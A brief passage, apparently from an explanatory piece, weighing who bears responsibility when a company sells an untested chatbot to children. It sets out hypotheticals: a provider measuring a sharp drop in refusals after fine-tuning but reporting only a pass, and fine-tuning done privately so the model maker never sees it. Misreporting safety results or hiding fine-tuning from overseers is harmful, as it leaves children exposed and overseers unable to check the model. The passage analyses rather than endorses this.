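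On these facts, the company bears more of the responsibility because it sold a chatbot to children without testing it on any harmful questions. That would be different if Microsoft had measured a sharp drop in refusals and reported only that the model had passed. If the company had instead tuned Llama on its own machines, Meta would never have seen the job or the result, and the company would bear nearly all the responsibility.
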